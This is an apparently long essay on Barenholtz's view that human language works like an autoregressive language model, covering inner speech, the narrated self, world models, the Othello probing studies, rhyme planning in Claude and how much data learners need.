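An experiment with LLMs might help show whether human talk of qualia began outside language. Researchers could train a model on text with all talk of inner experience removed, then prompt it to describe its own states. If the model produced the idea of indescribable feelings on its own, the idea would not need a feeling behind it. If it never did, that would be some evidence that human talk of qualia began outside language. Preparing the text would be very difficult, because ordinary words like "sore", "bright" and "bitter" describe experience.

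### Feeling as computation

In September 2025, Barenholtz published an essay called "Beyond Binding: Unified Consciousness as Recursive Global Computation". The binding problem is the question of how a brain that processes colour, shape and movement in different places produces one experience of a red ball rolling past. A recursive computation feeds its results back into itself, and a global one draws on the whole system. The subtitle therefore suggests that experience is unified because a single repeating process takes in everything at once.

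This is compatible with placing feeling in the embodied system if the process operates on sights, sounds and bodily states, with words as one more input. But "global" ought to include language. During a conversation, people are aware of the other person's face and their own half-formed reply at the same time. If one computation unifies the two, consciousness spans both the embodied system and the language system.

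The subtitle also makes the contrast with LLMs harder to defend. An LLM's autoregression is recursive and, within the model, fairly global. If that kind of computation were enough for consciousness, LLMs might already be conscious. Barenholtz would have to add that it matters what the computation is about. Yet he conjectures that perception and action continue sequences much as language does. If both systems follow the same procedure and only one of them feels, the difference must come from the code, the content or the material.

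The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If so, the embodied system feels because it belongs to a living body, and a robot that copied its computations would feel nothing. Barenholtz leans the other way, at least about language. He told Levin that "the mathematical structure is what's doing the work" and that the same structure can run in a completely different substrate.

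If he extended this to pain, a robot with the right sensors and computations could feel a burn, while a chatbot could only talk about one. Researchers have no agreed theory for deciding between these views. *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) calls understanding the biophysical basis of consciousness a "substantial challenge".

### Who speaks when the inner voice speaks

*This totally nails it* (2025), a blog post, reproduces a Substack piece in which Barenholtz asks readers to think for a minute, and then asks whether they willed the words in their heads or the words were "spooling out on their own". He answers that language runs in us and on us, "but it's not us". By "us" he means human animals, who want food, safety and sex and don't care about civilisation or justice. He argues that language surrounds the animal with rules and ideals that direct it as effectively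 as a boulder in its path. He thinks these ideals come from language, even though people call them their own.

Some of this is rhetoric. Barenholtz ends by asking what language wants, although a sequence can continue without wanting anything. The inner voice also needs the embodied system's help to direct behavior, because people follow rules partly out of fear, shame and loyalty, which are feelings.

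The subtitle of Barenholtz's January 2026 essay "Ego Death?" refers to "observerless phenomenology" and "the construction of self in the autoregressive framework". Phenomenology here means felt experience, and "observerless" means that nobody inside the head is watching it. Autoregression could build a self without an observer in roughly this way. A woman burns her hand and says "I was rushing", and a friend tells her that she always rushes. The next time something goes wrong, "I always rush" comes easily because it continues what she and others have already said about her. Each new sentence has to fit the earlier ones, which produces a fairly stable character. A chatbot can keep up a consistent "I" through a long conversation in the same way.

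Dennett proposed something similar decades ago when he called the self a "center of narrative gravity". An object's centre of gravity helps predict how the object will move, but nobody could find it by taking the object apart. A stronger claim appears in the programme notes for Theories of Everything's *The (Terrifying) Theory That Your Thoughts Were Never Your Own*, a conversation between Barenholtz and his colleague William Hahn. According to the notes, both men suggest that memory and the self are "merely informational tokens", though that wording is the programme's.

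These statements are inconsistent about who "we" are. In "You're an LLM", "you" are the linguistic system, but in the 2025 piece, "we" are the animal and language is something else. If the self is a story told in words, as the subtitle of "Ego Death?" suggests, then language makes up a large part of what people mean by "us". Barenholtz could reconcile the statements by using "self" only for the character in the story and attributing feeling to the animal. But then the burn never happens to the self, which is hard to believe when you are the one being burned.

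Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, who study experience from the first-person point of view, object that a basic kind of self exists before any story about it. In their view, when I feel a pain, I experience it as mine without having to reflect or say anything. If so, babies and animals have this basic self, and narration adds to it. Barenholtz can accept this with little change to his view, since the basic self would belong to the embodied system.

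The "ego death" in his title is a common name for episodes, often brought on by drugs or meditation, in which people report vivid experience but no sense of being someone. These reports suggest that feeling can continue without the narrated self, but they are weak evidence because people give them afterwards, from memory and in the first person. People may also be losing the sense of having a body in these episodes, rather than the narrated self.

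Psychiatry provides another case, "thought insertion", in which people experience thoughts in their own minds as someone else's. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) notes that philosophers use inner speech to help explain it. Thought insertion supports Barenholtz's suspicion that words in the head do not come with an owner, but it is a symptom of illness. Most people experience their inner speech as their own, so something in the mind normally connects that speech to the self, and Barenholtz needs to explain that connection too.

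### People with little inner speech

Some people say they have no inner voice. Jesse Koski told Science Focus, for *What your life would be like without an inner voice*, "I have no speech or words in my mind whatsoever", and said this had always been so. Barenholtz wrote about such people in "The Unspoken Word" in July 2025, claiming in the subtitle that they reveal "the true nature of language". They matter for his account of the self because, if inner narration builds the self, people who hear none should have a weaker one. Yet Koski refers to himself as "I" and describes a lasting fact about his own past.

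In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) ran four studies comparing 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. They proposed the name anendophasia for the absence of inner speech.

| Task | Result for people with little inner speech |
|---|---|
| Holding words in memory for a short time | Worse |
| Judging whether words rhyme | Worse |
| Switching between tasks | No difference related to inner speech |
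| Judgements of whether things look the same, where categories can bias perception | No difference related to inner speech |

The rhyme task used pictures, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice*. Participants therefore had to think of the names themselves before comparing the sounds.

The first two results give some reason to trust people's reports about their own minds. The researchers grouped participants by how they described their inner experience, and the groups then differed on tasks with right and wrong answers. The linguistic system evidently has some reliable information about what goes on inside a person, although the scores can't show whether this includes how anything feels.

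The task-switching result fits less well with the idea that inner speech directs behavior. Earlier research had suggested that people silently tell themselves what to do next when they change tasks, but people with little inner speech switched tasks as well as others did. They may have used other strategies, or their linguistic systems may have guided them without producing a voice they could hear.

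Barenholtz told Levin that language is a structure of relations and that sounds only carry it from one brain to another. His theory therefore allows that a person could narrate her life without hearing the narration, which makes it hard to use a lack of inner speech as evidence against him. The study did not measure the sense of self, so it did not test his account of the self. Researchers could ask both groups to describe themselves several times over a year. If inner narration holds the self together, the people who hear little of it should give less consistent descriptions.

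## Which human abilities language models reproduce

An LLM trained on text has learned from the products of the linguistic system and has no embodied system. If Barenholtz is right that the two systems are separate, it should have the abilities that language alone can support and lack those that need a body. The table sorts some human abilities on this basis and separates what Barenholtz has said from what only follows from his view.

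| Ability | Should an LLM have it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and everyday writing | Yes | Barenholtz says so |
| Reasoning in words | Yes, with human-like limits | Barenholtz says so |
| Facts that people write down | Yes | Inferred from his work on word associations |
| Puzzles people solve with mental pictures or pen and paper | Not reliably | Barenholtz says so |
| Sight and hearing | No | Barenholtz says so |
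| Pain and other feelings | No | Inferred from his placing feeling in the "animal" |
| Drives such as hunger | No | Inferred from his placing drives in the "animal" |
| Bodily skill | No | Inferred |

Barenholtz is most confident about conversation. In his replies to readers of "You're an LLM", he says LLMs have "parity or near parity on most language tasks".

An AI agent can pursue a goal for hours if someone gives it one, and training can leave it with lasting tendencies. These differ from a drive like hunger, which comes from a body running low on energy, but a system without hunger can still behave as though it wants something.

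Bodily skill seems to be the human ability that language models most clearly lack. The roboticist Martial Hebert told Fortune (2026) that picking up a cup involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact between them. He called this "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence". Barenholtz could agree that it is difficult and still think the brain continues movements much as it continues sentences. In his view, a model that has learned only from text can't have bodily skill, but a robot that has learned from what it sees and how it moves might.

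### Barenholtz's reply to Apple

In June 2025, Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

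M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks and 1,023 with ten. The models' performance collapsed as such puzzles grew harder, and they wrote fewer tokens on the harder ones.

Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, treats these failures as part of a deeper problem, the systems' lack of reliable models of the world. Barenholtz, in *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not*, attributes them to the human writing that the models learn from. He argues that people seldom write out long, flawless chains of logic because their memory of earlier steps fades. They skip steps and stop halfway, and a model trained on their writing learns these habits, including when to stop.

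This could explain why a model stops early. It explains less well why a model would make a wrong move before stopping, since the rule for moving the disks is short and appears in many textbooks. Barenholtz also does not compare people and models on the same puzzles. If he is right, people and models should start to fail at similar numbers of disks, and training models on longer worked solutions should change the number at which they fail.

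After a reader commented, Barenholtz added a postscript with a different explanation. He argues that people solve such puzzles with visual imagination and pen and paper, so the failures show "a limitation of language itself, not language models". This fits the aphasia study, in which patients with very little language solved abstract puzzles. If words are the wrong medium, longer solutions would not help much, and Barenholtz suggests connecting language models to visual ones instead.

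Later results fit the postscript better than the original argument. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent, so the models can't have inherited that failure from people. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

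### What models could do by the end of 2026

In his reply to Apple, Barenholtz allowed that models might one day use human tools better than humans do, because they can work with a long context without forgetting it. This has happened in mathematics. AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, in November 2026. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, confirmed the main result.

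The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next best models in its table.

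The agent still fell short on more than half of the projects. If Barenholtz is right, we would expect most failures in work that depends on looking and listening, such as animation or sound editing, and fewer in writing. We could test this by breaking the overall score down by type of project.

Even a breakdown would be hard to interpret, because current models do more than continue text. Many accept images, so "blind" no longer describes them well, although Barenholtz can treat an image as a prompt from outside language. Agents also run programs, search the web and read the results. When an agent tests its own code and fixes an error, some of its competence comes from the computer that ran the code.

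Reinforcement learning makes the greatest difference to Barenholtz's argument. Training on text alone adjusts a model's probabilities to match what people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers, and training raises the probability of the ones that succeed. The model is still autoregressive, because it generates each token from the tokens before it. But its probabilities now depend partly on which answers succeeded, and the corpus may not contain those answers. A proof by such a model shows how much autoregression can do, but it is weaker evidence on whether the statistics of human text were enough to produce it.

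*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point in Barenholtz's favour. It argues that an AI is a next-token predictor at the same level at which a person is a predictor of sensory data, and that both are something more at other levels. On this view, extra training doesn't make models less like people, but it does make them poor evidence that language needs nothing but itself. A model trained on text alone, with no later training and no tools, would be less capable but would test that claim more cleanly.

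### Inventing new symbols

One reader of "You're an LLM" objected that a system limited to its corpus could not invent new symbolic tools. The reader pointed out that scientists have created complex numbers, tensor calculus and Feynman diagrams, none of which existed in anyone's "training data". The reader proposed instead that symbols are built on perception and action. On this view, when scientists meet something their symbols can't describe, they return to experiment and use what they learn to reshape the symbols.

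Complex numbers are a poor example for the reader because they came from working with symbols. The equation x³ = 15x + 4 has the solution x = 4, but the standard formula gives it as the sum of the cube roots of 2 + √−121 and 2 − √−121. In the sixteenth century, Rafael Bombelli applied ordinary arithmetic to √−1 and found that these cube roots were 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1, which add up to 4. He did this without any experiment, by following the rules of algebra even where they seemed to make no sense. Feynman diagrams are a better example for the reader because they are pictures and physicists check the calculations behind them against measurements.

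In the 2025 talk that Ludditus transcribed, Barenholtz argued that mathematics borrowed the idea of symbols from language. His example was someone saying "That's a cat over there", which, he said, "picks out an object". The example seems to conflict with his claim that words don't refer.

If the objection is that an AI can only rearrange what people already know, the Poincaré result refutes it, because nobody had described those spheres before. But mathematicians had posed the problem in their own terms, and a model can solve it without introducing a new concept or notation the way Bombelli did. A better counterexample would be a new concept or notation that an AI introduced and mathematicians then adopted for other problems.

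The reader may also be partly right about feedback. The reader's main point was that invention needs something to correct its mistakes. That correction doesn't have to come through a body, since a program like Lean can reject a faulty step in a proof, but it still comes from outside the corpus.

### The dispute over world models

Marcus thinks AI fails for lack of world models, while Barenholtz doubts that minds or machines need them. Barenholtz told Levin that language "doesn't need a world model", and he made the general case in his February 2026 essay "The End of the World (Models)". In a Substack note of 5 June 2026 that links to the essay, he uses AI video as an example. Generated objects fall, collide and pass behind one another, although nobody gave the system a gravity constant or a program for collisions. The system produces each frame from the previous ones. He argues that physics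 appears in the output because it shaped the training recordings, and that the model needs only "the fingerprints" that the world's constraints leave on the data. If the next step in the sequence is an action, and its consequence becomes the next input, the same process starts to look like an agent moving through a world.

The idea has a history in robotics. According to Quanta Magazine, Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models by the late 1980s and declared that "the world is its own best model".

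Training might have built something in the network that does the job of a physics engine, even though nobody installed one. But generated videos do not always follow the rules of what they depict. Marcus describes a generated video of a chess game in which a player reaches across the board and slides his opponent's pawn sideways. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it has learned.

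The best-known attempt used the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, researchers trained a small GPT-style model to predict legal moves from records of games. The records showed where players placed discs, but not which discs each move turned over, and the model received no rules. They then successfully trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to read the colour of every square from the model's internal activity. When the researchers altered that activity to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

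*LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that the probe alone was weak evidence because it was nonlinear, and therefore powerful enough to compute the board on its own from a compressed list of moves. A linear probe could not have done that, because it can only add up weighted activity. Later work found that a linear probe also succeeds, and that changing the activity it reads makes the model play moves that are legal on the altered board. *Beyond World Models* (2025) cites similar evidence from models trained on chess.

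Researchers have also looked for maps in general language models. Ericsson (2024) summarises a 2023 study by Gurnee and colleagues, who tried to extract a map of the world and a sense of time from an LLM's internal activity. Barenholtz has a good answer, since his paper on word associations found much of the same information in simple patterns, like texts mentioning Paris more often with Lyon than with Osaka.

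This answer doesn't work for Othello. Fixed associations can record the position of Paris because it stays the same, but an Othello board changes with every move, and a single disc can turn over many times. To compute a disc's colour, the model has to combine the moves in the right order, often for a position that never occurred in training.

Other models do seem to rely on fingerprints. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave driving directions in New York City with near-perfect accuracy but had no accurate internal map of the city. Its performance dropped when the researchers closed streets and added detours. Checking whether each predicted turn is valid is a weak test of the model's map, because many wrong maps allow the same turn. A stricter test checks whether the model allows the same onward journeys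 after two different routes to the same corner.

The New York model shows what a system loses by having no map. People who know a neighbourhood can usually find a way round a closed street, which is hard to explain if they only continue familiar routes. Rats have cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, that fire when the animal is in a particular place. Barenholtz suggests that people may not need world models either, but he has to account for both of these facts.

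Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, rejects the choice between token prediction and world models and calls LLMs a "degenerate special case" of world models. If a world model is any internal representation of how outside things are arranged and behave, the Othello model has one of the game. This result contradicts Barenholtz's claim in his note that generative models do not contain "anything like a simulator or an inner scene", but it supports his other claim, that sequences alone can be enough to learn from.

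The moves determine the board, so Barenholtz could say, correctly in one sense, that the board was always part of the structure of the game records. But then "structure in the data" includes the state of the world that produced the data, and a model that has recovered that state has a world model. The same problem arose with his Fibonacci experiments, where a rule also counted as structure once a network could learn it.

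### Planning a rhyme

Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, patterns of activity for possible last words such as "rabbit" were already present. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

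*Memory Isn't Real*, an unsigned essay with views close to Barenholtz's, denies that such look-ahead is planning in the usual sense, because each token still comes from a single computation. Barenholtz says in replies to readers that generating one token at a time can take the future into account, based on the words so far and how they usually continue.

Barenholtz is right that this kind of planning is compatible with autoregression. The model works out a likely ending from the first line and then uses it to choose the words that lead there. But "planning" seems a fair name for this, since removing the intended ending changed the rest of the line. The result also weakens a possible objection to his theory, that people plan ahead when they speak. Speakers who know where a sentence is going could still be generating it word by word.

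### How much language a learner needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than LLMs do. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an estimate by the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank that toddlers begin to form sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. Frank says that if you train GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". The summary of *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (The Information Bottleneck, 2026), an interview with the linguist Tal Linzen, gives about 100 million words for children and trillions for LLMs.

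Barenholtz calls this gap "gaping" and offers two replies. He thinks current training is crude, since developers feed as much data as they can to the largest model they can build. Children get a better curriculum because they hear words along with related sights and sounds, in situations where the words matter, and he expects that something similar would help LLMs. He also suggests that how a system is trained may not matter. If producing one token at a time "solves language", he finds it unreasonable to suppose that people use a completely different mechanism.

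The amount of data matters to Barenholtz's argument, even though two systems can reach the same skill by different routes, because the argument starts from the fact that an LLM can learn language from text alone. If an LLM can do so only with ten thousand times what a child hears, the child must be drawing on something besides the statistics of words. In his own reply, he names a candidate, which is experience of the things people are talking about. He can accept this and still hold that adults use language without drawing on such experience, but he would then have to defend separate claims about how people acquire language and how they use it afterwards.

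The extra data may also change how closely models resemble people. Linzen's laboratory compares models with human eye movements and reading times, and the interview discusses the unexpected finding that models match human language processing less closely as they get better at predicting the next word. One likely reason is that a model trained on trillions of words can predict rare names and phrases that would slow a human reader down. Barenholtz's reply to Apple suggests another reason, because he thinks human context fades with distance while an LLM's context stays intact. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training models on as much language as a child encounters, with and without a memory that fades, and checking which predicts reading times best.
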